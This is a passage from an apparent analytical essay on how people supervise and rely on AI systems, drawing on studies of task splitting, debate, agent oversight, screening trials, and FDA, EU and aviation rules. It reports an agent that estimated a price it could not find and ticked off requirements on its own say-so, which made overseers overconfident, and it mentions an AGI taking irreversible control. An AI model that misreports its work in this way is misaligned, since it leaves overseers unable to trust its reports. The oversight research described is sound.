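The objection is strongest where the check depends on judgement, and it grows stronger as the system's error rate falls below the supervisor's break-even point. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to ask her an easier question or to send her only the cases where she is likely to help.

### Splitting the task

One proposal is to divide a problem into parts small enough to check separately. This works well in mathematics. Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* describes how mathematicians can split a problem into pieces, solve them one by one and reassemble them, because software confirms that each piece is correct.

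In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried splitting on questions that have no such software. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini divided each question into parts, answered them, and gave each answer a confidence score. People answered the parts that scored below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, and the model combined all the answers into one.

Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual questions that required a web search. It fell by almost 42 points on difficult science questions and did not change on three sets of questions about detecting deception. The experiment used only about 10 to 30 questions from most sets, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

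How the model divided the task may explain the failure on deception. People were supposed to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously, but the model divided up the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none of the parts concerned the AI's behaviour. A supervisor who approves every part can therefore miss an error in the division itself, and she may need to understand the whole task to notice it.

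### Letting two systems argue

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person decides which made the better case. Suppose one system argues that a patient is unlikely to have sepsis because his pulse is normal. The other replies that his beta blockers are slowing it. A nurse who didn't know this could look up the drug and check the patient's medicine chart to settle a question she could not have answered alone.

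The method works only if at least one system knows about the problem and has a reason to mention it. If both overlook the beta blockers, the debate won't alert the nurse to them. If the dispute depends on a fact she cannot check, the more persuasive system may win. Xu and colleagues cite a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei as a prominent example of how less capable people might supervise more capable AI, but note that evidence from tests remains limited.

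### Reviewing only disagreements

*Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2019) proposed a simpler use of a second system, which does the same task independently. A person reviews only the cases where the two systems disagree and does not need to know how either one works.

In one experiment, the neural network ResNet-50 misidentified 25.2 per cent of images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. A second network, VGG-16, gave a different answer from ResNet-50 for 23.3 per cent of the images. If a person corrected ResNet-50's errors on all the disputed images, its error rate would fall to 10.7 per cent. Correcting its errors on the same number of randomly chosen images would lower the rate only to 19.3 per cent.

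Nobody actually reviewed the images, because Fridman and colleagues assumed that the person would always be right. If she is right about a share r of the disputed images, the error rate is

10.7% + 23.3% × (1 − r).

At r = 0.8, this gives 15.4 per cent. ResNet-50 was right about only 37.6 per cent of the disputed images, so a reviewer who gets more of them right improves the result, even if she is much less accurate than the network overall. This is a real alternative to the task version of the standard, although images on which two networks disagree may also be difficult for people.

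On the remaining 10.7 per cent, both networks gave the same wrong answer, so the reviewer never sees those images. They make up about one in seven of the images on which the networks agreed, so agreement does not prove that an answer is right.

The team also compared the steering of Tesla's Autopilot with that of its own neural network. Using one second of disagreement between the two, the team could predict with 90.4 per cent accuracy whether Autopilot would disengage in the next five seconds. But the test used equal amounts of ordinary driving and driving around disengagements, which is much rarer on the road. If 10 of every 1,000 moments came just before a disengagement, and a warning based on these predictions were wrong 9.6 per cent of the time for both kinds of moment, it would correctly flag about 9 of the 10 but also wrongly flag about 95 of the other 990. More than nine in ten warnings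 would then be false.

### What people add to a more accurate model

A hospital could also use the system's confidence to decide which cases to send to a person. Xu and colleagues tested this in the same study, with more than 420 members of the public. They took questions from nine collections and left out one that was too easy for the model. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9 per cent of the test questions correctly, while the majority answer from people was correct for 49.9 per cent.

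People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have scored about 78 per cent. The best rule based on confidence scored 69.3 per cent. That was 0.4 points better than the model alone, and the study was far too small to distinguish this gain from chance. The model was often about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to when it needed help, and no guide at all on the deception questions.

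The researchers then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent. The model alone scored 37.7 per cent, so people with this help outscored it by less than one question out of 122.

People learned from the model but did not become reliably better at catching its errors. The model was right on fewer than four in ten questions, but these accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on these questions and by 5.3 points on the rest, where the gain could be due to chance. People also tended to settle on the model's first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

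None of the participants was recruited for expertise, and the researchers say that specialists might do better on the harder questions. The study is more informative about supervisors who know less than the system, as experts will if systems overtake them. In one set of deception questions, people were better at spotting social manipulation, while the model was better at spotting technical threats. To exploit such differences, a hospital would need a way to recognise which cases people judge better, and which the model does, before anyone knew the answer.

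### Checking the work of an AI agent

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching websites and comparing prices, so its supervisor has to check a long record of those steps as well as the answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The tasks were within the participants' abilities, and no lives were at risk.

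In the first study, participants asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

The second study compared ways of summarising the agent's record. Participants rejected 39 per cent of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 per cent when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants used the designs on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan had reassured them, although the agent had carried out one step badly.

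For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the record. Participants who found an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 seconds with the ordinary display. Overall accuracy was 77 per cent with the new interface and 73 per cent with the ordinary display, a difference too small and uncertain to count as an improvement.

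The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. But when they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. The green ticks beside completed requirements may have contributed to the higher confidence. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement it wrongly reported as complete also got one.

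These are small studies with wide margins of error. Still, they show that people can find it hard to supervise a task they are able to do themselves. Many participants in the last study used the browser to do the task themselves, which is a sound way to check but saves no work. Someone supervising a system that outperformed her could not check it this way.

### What high-reliability engineers require

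All these aids are meant to help people find errors in a system's output. High-reliability engineers try to prevent errors before a system enters service, so they expect its builders to understand it. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an essay by a physicist whose former colleagues built missile guidance systems and spacecraft instruments, explains how these engineers work.

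The engineers establish what a device must do in every situation that matters, and which temperatures, loads and attacks it will face. They then build models that predict its performance from the properties of its parts. Their tests produce detailed measurements as well as a pass or fail, because a gap between measurement and prediction can reveal something missing from the models. One team built a component for the Parker Solar Probe that worked the first time the probe entered the sun's outer atmosphere, although nobody could have tested it there beforehand.

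This method requires a deeper form of the workings version of the standard, because the builders must predict what will happen in conditions they have never tried. They don't have to meet the task version, since an engineer can know exactly how accurate a sensor should be without being able to sense anything near the sun herself.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued that AI developers should adopt safety practices from other engineering fields, including specifications hundreds of pages long. One essay questions whether this would work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match highly capable people at almost any work. Its example is an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody in 1994 could have specified how Amazon should run a modern cloud computing business, because no such business existed. Much of the value of an AGI would come from doing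 things nobody had thought of, so nobody could list the right actions in advance.

The author nevertheless thinks that AGI will need this kind of engineering. Like the solar probe, an AGI would have to work the first time, because developers can run safe tests but cannot rehearse the first occasion on which it could take irreversible control. A specification might have to describe the AGI's motives instead of its actions, and the author admits not knowing how anyone would write or test such a specification.

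Some readers of the essay think this standard is too strict. One suggests making AI extremely reliable at narrow tasks, such as resisting a certain kind of attack 99.99 per cent of the time. The author replies that a car can be that reliable on a warm, dry track and still fail at speed in cold rain. Another reader recommends specifying the outcomes that must never happen and the conditions that could lead to them, as safety engineers do to prevent industrial accidents. This list would be shorter than a list of every correct action, but somebody would still have to foresee the dangerous conditions.

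A third suggestion is to combine many imperfect AI systems into a reliable one. If three systems each fail once in 1,000 cases, and fail independently, at least two will fail on the same case only about three times in a million. But copies of the same model may all fail on the same case, and a majority vote would then not correct the error.

Most life-critical tools are easier to specify than an AGI that runs a company. A hospital could require a sepsis alarm to sound within an hour for 95 per cent of patients who develop sepsis. But if the alarm is a large neural network, researchers can explain only fragments of its calculation using mechanistic interpretability. Its builders can measure how well it performs in the patients they test, but they have no equivalent of the models that predicted how the solar probe's component would behave, so they cannot work out from the network's parts what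 it will do in a patient unlike any of those tested.

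## Relying on proven performance instead of understanding

Doctors often cannot predict from a drug's chemistry how it will affect an unusual patient, but they prescribe it because trials have shown that it works. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should judge opaque learned models the same way. His argument is the main rival to the standard because it makes performance, rather than anyone's understanding, the test for using a tool.

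### London's argument from medicine

Besides aspirin, London cites lithium, which doctors have used for half a century to stabilise patients' moods although researchers still aren't sure why it works. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) states the inference that if a doctor may prescribe a drug without knowing how it works, or why it harms some patients and not others, she may also rely on an AI system that is generally reliable but unexplained.

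London adds that explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this theory was false. A similar theory led doctors to treat advanced breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy followed by bone marrow transplants. In both cases doctors could explain the treatment clearly, but the explanation was wrong and patients suffered as a result.

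His third point is that accuracy saves lives. Suppose a readable model misses 7 per cent of cancers and an opaque one misses 5 per cent. Among 2,000 patients with cancer, a hospital that insists on the readable model misses 40 more. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless the models offer another benefit that makes up for the loss.

Hatherley (2025), in *Data over dialogue*, argues that preferring a more accurate black box could itself be the lethal prejudice, because a less accurate model that doctors can interpret might lead to better results for patients. This is possible, but the flat-pricing experiments are a reason not to assume it, because people who could see the model's weights corrected fewer of its worst mistakes. To find out which model is better for patients, a hospital would have to compare how they fare when doctors use each one, which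 is a test of performance.

London limits his argument to fields where people know little about causes. He contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where engineers know the loads and materials well enough to explain why a bridge will stand. Boeing's engineers knew how the MCAS software worked, so the company can't use his argument to excuse leaving it out of its manuals.

Another objection concerns what doctors owe their patients. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* points out that medicine also involves relations between people, and that an opaque system deprives patients of answers to important questions about their treatment. Patients would lose those answers even if the system never made a mistake, so better performance cannot answer this objection.

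### His reply to the asthma case

London also responds to the example of the pneumonia models that rated asthma patients as low risk. He says the rating was a mistake only if the models were supposed to estimate how patients would do without treatment. The data recorded deaths under ordinary hospital care, and asthma patients did die less often under that care. A hospital could use the same models to find patients who might need more than the usual care, but it should not use them to decide whom to send home unless someone has tested them for that decision. London would have hospitals test a tool for each specific decision and allow no untested uses.

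He is right that the pneumonia data could not show whom to send home. But testing that decision directly would mean sending some low-scoring patients home and counting the deaths. Researchers using a readable model found the asthma problem on a graph before anyone was harmed. A trial would have found it only after asthma patients had died, and might have missed it if nobody had counted those patients separately.

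### The black-box surgeon

In February 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued for relying on performance by asking a question on Twitter, which *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* quotes in full. A cancer patient must choose between an AI surgeon that cures 90 per cent of patients but cannot explain how it works, and a human surgeon who cures 80 per cent. Hinton asks whether the patient would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. The University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* reports that he has also used the example of people recognising a written number without being able to explain how they do it.

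The AI researcher Kate Crawford replied that the patient should ask about the 10 per cent whom the AI surgeon fails to cure. If it had learned mainly from data on white men, it might consistently do worse for women and Black patients. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* develops her point by asking how far the two surgeons' failures overlap. If the AI fails only on the most severe cancers, which the human surgeon cannot cure either, every patient should choose the AI. If the two fail for different reasons, some patients would be better off with the human.

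Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients have typical tumours and 200 have unusual ones. The AI cures 97 per cent of the typical cases and 62 per cent of the unusual ones, or 900 patients in total. Human surgeons cure 80 per cent of both kinds, or 800 patients. A hospital that sends typical cases to the AI and unusual ones to human surgeons would cure 936. Many more patients would die if the AI were banned, but a patient with an unusual tumour who relied on the overall cure rates would choose the AI, even though a human surgeon would be more likely to cure them.

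The hospital can learn this from its results without knowing how the AI works, and doing so meets the limits version of the standard. But it has to record whether each tumour is unusual. If the AI's failures depend on something nobody records, such as the type of scanner, the hospital will see only its average performance.

A cure rate also describes only past performance. In *All Boxes Are Black* (2020), the data practitioner Vicki Boykis offers a choice between two opaque AI surgeons that each cure 80 per cent of patients. One runs on outdated software and the other on spreadsheet formulas. Their cure rates don't show which will still work after the hospital replaces its computers.

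### Reliability as a reason to believe

Hinton's question assumes that a good record is a sufficient reason for trust. Process reliabilism, a theory of knowledge associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, supports this assumption. It holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot describe the process. For example, most people trust their eyesight because it is reliable, though they cannot explain how it works.

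Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied the theory to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- verification and validation, which check that the program does what its designers intended and that its results fit the world
- robustness analysis, which checks whether the results survive changes in the assumptions
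- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) extend the theory to medical AI and argue that explanations do not remove the need for trust. If a second program produces a heat map to explain the first, the doctor still needs a reason to believe the map is accurate, and she usually cannot follow the second program either.

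*AI and the expert* (Ross, 2022) compares the user of an opaque system to a layperson who relies on an expert. People leave their homes when meteorologists forecast a hurricane, although they could not follow the reasoning behind the forecast. Ross argues that this is reasonable and ethical, and could be a model for using opaque AI. The comparison is weaker for large neural networks, because other meteorologists can follow the reasoning and dispute it, but nobody can yet do this for the whole calculation of a large network.

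Reliabilism also requires more than a high test score. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs. It learned to distinguish people who had criminal convictions or were wanted by the police from people with no convictions, and reached an AUC of 0.954. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original score was not an accident of the training method. Durán argues that a face gives no grounds for believing that someone is a criminal, however well the network sorts the photographs. Recognising this takes enough knowledge of the subject to reject the task itself. A user can therefore rely on a system without understanding its workings only if somebody else has applied such knowledge to the task.

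A justified belief may not be enough to justify an action. Durán and Jongsma accept that a doctor with a trustworthy diagnosis must still deliberate about what to do. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an opaque system that recommends chemotherapy. The recommendation may contain a judgement about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life, and neither doctor nor patient can find out what it was. Proven performance is therefore a better basis for accepting a diagnosis than for accepting a treatment.

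### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Véliz and colleagues point out that aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data.

Véliz and colleagues also give an example of a model that becomes outdated. People who live near a toxic factory have a higher risk of severe cancer, and a model correctly uses their postcode to interpret doubtful scans. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the model now overestimates how serious these patients' cancers are, so some patients have unnecessary operations. This harm is hard to notice because a patient who recovers from an unnecessary operation looks like a success. They say that only randomised trials can reveal it.

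Many drugs also leave time to react if they cause harm, though some cause it suddenly. A doctor can often start a patient on a small dose, watch for side effects and stop the drug if they appear. An automated car that fails to brake leaves almost no time to react, and a faulty update can reach every hospital that uses a program on the same day.

In other ways software is easier to test than a drug. A hospital can refuse updates, record every output, and compare two versions on the same patients' records. London notes that people can measure and improve a program more easily than a doctor's judgement. The comparison with drugs works best for a model that nobody changes, used for a slow disease in patients like those in the trial, and worst for a frequently updated system that acts within seconds.

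### What trials of screening show

In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists with AI found more breast cancers than radiologists without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) later reported the trial's main result, on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of the last scheduled screening. These include cancers that the screening missed, which could not appear in the earlier count of detected cancers.

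The researchers had randomly assigned the women either to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to a method in which software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist then read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores.

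| | With AI support | Standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI support was 0.88 times the standard rate (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The team had decided in advance to accept the new method as no worse if the confidence interval excluded an increase of more than 20 per cent, which it narrowly did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as "fewer missed cancer cases", but a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance.

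The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it may overstate the benefit. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. Radiologists with AI found about 14 more cancers per 10,000 women, but there were only about two fewer interval cancers per 10,000. Most of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could help separate these possibilities.

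MASAI tested the software together with radiologists, at least one of whom read every mammogram. The trial is strong evidence for using the software this way, but it does not show that the software could work alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone detected about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 0.98, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). Even in that trial, mammograms that the AI flagged went to a consensus conference. The review advises against combining the results of these trials because each addressed a different question.

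Results from ordinary use are also encouraging. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that, in a study of 463,094 women, German radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI and 5.7 without it. In Denmark, the detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after the national programme introduced AI, while false positives fell. Neither study assigned women at random, so differences between the women or the radiologists could explain part of the gain.

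Evidence of this quality takes years to collect. The first women joined MASAI in April 2021, and the interval cancer results appeared in January 2026. A developer could release several new versions of a program in that time, and a hospital would have to decide whether the trial's results still applied to the current one.

Autonomous eye screening goes further, because no expert checks the result before the patient receives it. In 2018 Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published a trial of a system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The trial tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. After a short training course, staff with no experience of eye imaging photographed the patients' retinas, and the software's result determined whether each patient should see a specialist. The system detected more than mild disease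 in 87 per cent of the patients who had it and correctly cleared 91 per cent of the others.

The staff could not have made the diagnosis themselves, so they fail the task version of the standard completely. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. At these rates, the system misses 13 of them and refers about 84 patients without the disease to a specialist. The staff have almost no chance of catching the 13. The system may still prevent blindness if many of the patients would otherwise have had no eye examination. The disease usually progresses slowly, so another screening a year later may find cases the first one missed.

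*Black-box assisted medical decisions* takes a stricter view, allowing a doctor to use an opaque system if she can independently confirm its result. Eye screening meets this condition only for the patients the system refers, because a specialist examines them. Nobody confirms the result for the patients it clears, including everyone whose disease it misses.

### How much testing can prove

A few hundred patients are enough to estimate an error rate of about 10 per cent. Much rarer failures need much larger trials. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each case, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

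(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system handles 300 cases without a failure, its true failure rate could still be 1 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a failure. If one failure occurs, the test needs about 47,000 cases.

The bound applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose one patient in 200 takes beta blockers. A test on 30,000 patients that found no failures would include only about 150 of them, so the failure rate for that group could still be as high as 2 per cent. The bound also assumes that somebody recognises every failure, and recognising one may take years for a disease such as breast cancer.

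In civil aviation, showing that a system is reliable enough by testing alone is impractical. Engineers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure of a system per billion flight hours, and demonstrating this would require three billion hours of testing without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years, and any significant change to the software would raise doubts about whether the earlier hours still counted. Simulators can run faster, but they reproduce only the conditions that their programmers thought of.

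Aviation engineers therefore combine tests with knowledge of how the parts work. Suppose two independent control channels each fail once in 30,000 hours, and either can fly the aircraft alone. Both would fail in the same hour only about once in 900 million hours, and engineers could test each channel's failure rate in 90,000 hours. But if one failure in 1,000 disables both channels, double failures occur about once in 30 million hours. To rule out shared causes, engineers have to study the power supplies, sensors and code the channels share.

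Two neural networks trained on similar data may share weaknesses that nobody can find by inspecting their parts. Performance evidence can therefore replace understanding for an eye-screening program, where a trial can measure the relevant error rate, but not for a learned model that must almost never fail, unless engineers can limit the harm in some other way.

### Safeguards around an opaque system

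*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". An unreliable part can be safe if something else prevents its failures from causing harm, and a reliable one can be dangerous in the wrong setting. People who rely on proven performance therefore need safeguards around the system.

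Operating limits restrict a system to the conditions in which its makers have tested it. London proposes that developers look for the point at which a system stops being accurate and tell users about it, much as a drug's label lists the illnesses it treats. But a written limit may have little effect. Dobbe describes a 2016 crash in Florida in which a Tesla's Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry crossing the road, and the driver was killed. The NTSB found that Autopilot was not designed to recognise such a lorry, and that the car let drivers use it in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. Preventing Autopilot from engaging on roads with crossing traffic would have enforced the limit. Even an enforced limit protects people only from dangers that somebody has identified. For example, a hospital that had never thought about beta blockers would not exclude patients who take them.

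Monitoring after release can find problems that the tests missed, but only after they have affected some patients. Suppose a sepsis alarm monitors 200 patients a week and misses one case a week, then an update doubles that rate. Over four weeks the hospital should expect eight missed cases instead of four. If it investigates whenever it counts eight or more, it has about a 55 per cent chance of catching the fault in its first four weeks. It will also investigate about one in 20 four-week periods in which nothing has changed. A developer who combines data from 50 hospitals could notice the change within a week, but the combined figures could hide a fault that affects only one hospital.

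Somebody also has to understand what the data mean. In Dobbe's account of Leveson's method, whoever controls a process must observe its state, be able to change it, and have a model of how the process behaves. A person in control also needs a model of how the AI behaves. This requirement is weaker than the workings version of the standard, but it still rules out relying on a system when nobody knows anything about it except its average score.

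An automatic fallback takes over when a system fails. The eye-screening program's fallback is simple. If the program cannot grade the photographs, it returns no result and the patient sees a specialist, as happened for about 4 per cent of patients in the trial. A fallback needs a sign that something is wrong and a safe action to take. The sepsis alarm gives no such sign when it assigns a risk of 0.2, with high confidence, to a patient on beta blockers. Stopping is usually safe for a train but impossible for an aircraft in flight. If the fallback is to hand control to a person, that person may have no time to respond, or may have lost the skill through lack of practice.

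An assurance case combines the tests, limits, monitoring and fallbacks in a single argument. It can expose a gap, such as a fallback that depends on the same sensor as the system it is meant to replace. But its conclusion depends on how well the evidence applies to the proposed use. A hospital might cite the MASAI trial to justify letting software clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist. The trial's figures would be accurate, and a reviewer would reject the argument only if she knew that a radiologist had read every low-risk mammogram in the trial.

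## How laws and standards word the requirement

Several laws cover what doctors, pilots and soldiers must understand about the automated tools they rely on. Most place the duty on the company that makes the tool or the organisation that uses it. Pilots are the main exception, because they have to pass tests themselves.

### The American exemption for decision support

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing or treating patients as a medical device, but in 2016 Congress exempted some programs that advise health professionals. To qualify, a program must work from ordinary medical information, such as test results and guidelines, and must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must support a professional's decision without directing it. It must also be designed to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations,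 so that she relies mainly on her own judgement.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets this last condition, which it calls Criterion 4. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the condition in other ways. The FDA recommends that developers state which patients the program is for, list the information it uses, and describe in plain language how they developed and tested it. The FDA also recommends that the program show the professional anything missing or unexpected in a patient's data. These recommendations combine the workings and limits versions of the standard.

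In one of the FDA's qualifying examples, a program reads the record of a patient with end-stage kidney disease and lists treatment options from practice guidelines. It names the guidelines, shows how the patient's details match the criteria for each option, and reports whether any expected information was missing. The decision is not urgent, and the doctor has the training to understand the guidelines. The doctor can therefore notice if the program has matched the patient to the wrong criterion.

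In another example, which fails the requirement, a program uses a woman's medical record and the radiologist's report to suggest follow-up options after her annual mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and publishes a summary of its performance, but does not adequately disclose which information the program considers, how the cases were distributed, or which variables most influenced a suggestion. The cases could include 10,000 from each clinic, or 91,000 from one and 1,000 from each of the others. A doctor who doesn't know how the cases were distributed cannot judge whether the results apply to her patients.

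The second program fails the criterion because its developer left out details. The FDA does not object to machine learning itself, so the program might qualify if the developer published those details and listed the most influential variables with each suggestion. But if the model were a large neural network, that list would be a post-hoc explanation, and two models that behave differently can produce the same explanation. The program might then formally meet the criterion even though doctors still could not predict what it would do for the next patient.

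A program that fails Criterion 4 can still be sold, but the FDA regulates it as a device and can require evidence that it is safe and effective. Clairity Breast reached the market as a device, although no radiologist can check its five-year risk figure by looking at the image. American law therefore treats understanding as a way to avoid device regulation, and relies on evidence of performance where understanding is missing. This approach is closer to London's position than to the standard.

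Software for urgent decisions cannot qualify for the exemption. The FDA reasons that a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. Its examples of regulated devices include software that detects sepsis from patient records and sounds an alarm. Replacing the alarm's neural network with a formula that any nurse could read would not exempt the software, because the nurse would still lack time to review the formula. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against a program that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate one that predicts them for the next 24 hours.

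Developers have to guess about cases that fall between these clear ones. The FDA has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). A surgeon whose patient has acute abdominal pain may have several hours to decide, or very little time if the appendix is about to burst.

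The FDA also prefers programs that offer a list of options to those that give one answer, although it will not enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate. In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, lists misled radiologists more often than single answers did, even though a list appears to leave more to the doctor's judgement. This result shows that somebody should test the FDA's preference, but not that the preference is wrong, because it comes from a single experiment that involved scans, which the exemption excludes.

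Under this exemption, the FDA looks at what the developer intends and discloses, and doesn't require doctors to take a test. It says that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether professionals can review the recommendations.

### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on the providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. A provider develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer, such as a hospital, uses it. High-risk systems include tools that decide which emergency patients to treat first and many medical devices. The Act calls both providers and deployers "operators". The person at the screen is one of the "natural persons" who oversee the system.

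Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to do the following:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
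- stop the system safely

This is mostly the limits version of the standard. It calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias but does not require anyone to measure whether they resist it.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work. Authority matters because of the bind Woods described, in which people are responsible for a decision but lack the authority to make it. A hospital that punished its surgeons for overriding a program would struggle to show that it had given them this authority.

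Article 4 of the EU's AI Act concerns general knowledge of AI and applies to all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. In July 2026 the EU weakened this duty through the Digital Omnibus. Companies must now take measures that support the development of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets the old and new wording side by side.

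The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states in its preamble that the stricter duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small companies in particular. A hospital whose staff learned nothing from a course might have broken the old rule but would probably comply with the new one. The change may weaken supervision only slightly, since nobody has shown that general courses help people catch a particular tool's errors.

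The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as sorting emergency patients, 16 months later than planned. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were not ready. Of the three articles, only Article 4 already applies.

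The amendments also changed which components count as safety components, a category that helps determine whether a system is high-risk. Legislators say that a system meant only to assist users, improve performance or add convenience has no safety function. But the definition still includes components whose failure endangers people, so a company probably can't avoid Article 14 just by calling its product an assistant.

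If nobody can understand a high-risk system's relevant limitations, its provider cannot meet Article 14 and should not sell it for high-risk use. How often this happens will depend on how regulators interpret "relevant". Nobody knows all the limitations of a large language model, so a strict reading could exclude such models from high-risk work, while under a loose reading a leaflet listing the known weaknesses might be enough.

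### Pilots and learned systems in aviation

The AI Act mostly leaves aviation to its own regulators. Article 14 does not apply directly to products covered by certain sectoral laws, including aviation law, but legislators expect corresponding requirements to be added to those laws later.

Pilots face a stricter check than doctors do. To fly an airliner in Europe, a pilot needs a type rating, a qualification for one type of aircraft. To earn it, she takes an approved course on the aircraft's systems and procedures and passes a written exam of at least 100 questions. She then takes a skill test, usually in a simulator, in which an examiner introduces failures such as the loss of an engine. She must pass another check every year to keep the rating.

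The test comes close to measuring a hit rate, because the examiner can see whether the pilot notices a failure and responds correctly. But examiners can test only what the manufacturer has disclosed, and pilots with valid ratings for the 737 MAX had never been told about MCAS. The test also covers flying by hand, where pilots must meet a fixed standard but don't have to show that they fly better than the autopilot.

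Instructors cannot teach pilots the full logic of a large neural network, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants other evidence from developers. Its 2024 concept paper proposed that they document how they selected their data and trained the model, define the conditions in which it may operate, and give crews explanations suited to the task and the time available. In November 2025, EASA proposed specifications for machine-learning systems that assist people or work with them as a team. Under this approach, specialists would examine how a model was built, and pilots would mainly need to know when they can rely on it.

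### Weapons

The AI Act excludes systems used only for military or defence purposes. The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapon systems. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status, and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The armed services must train operators and commanders in the system's capabilities and limits.

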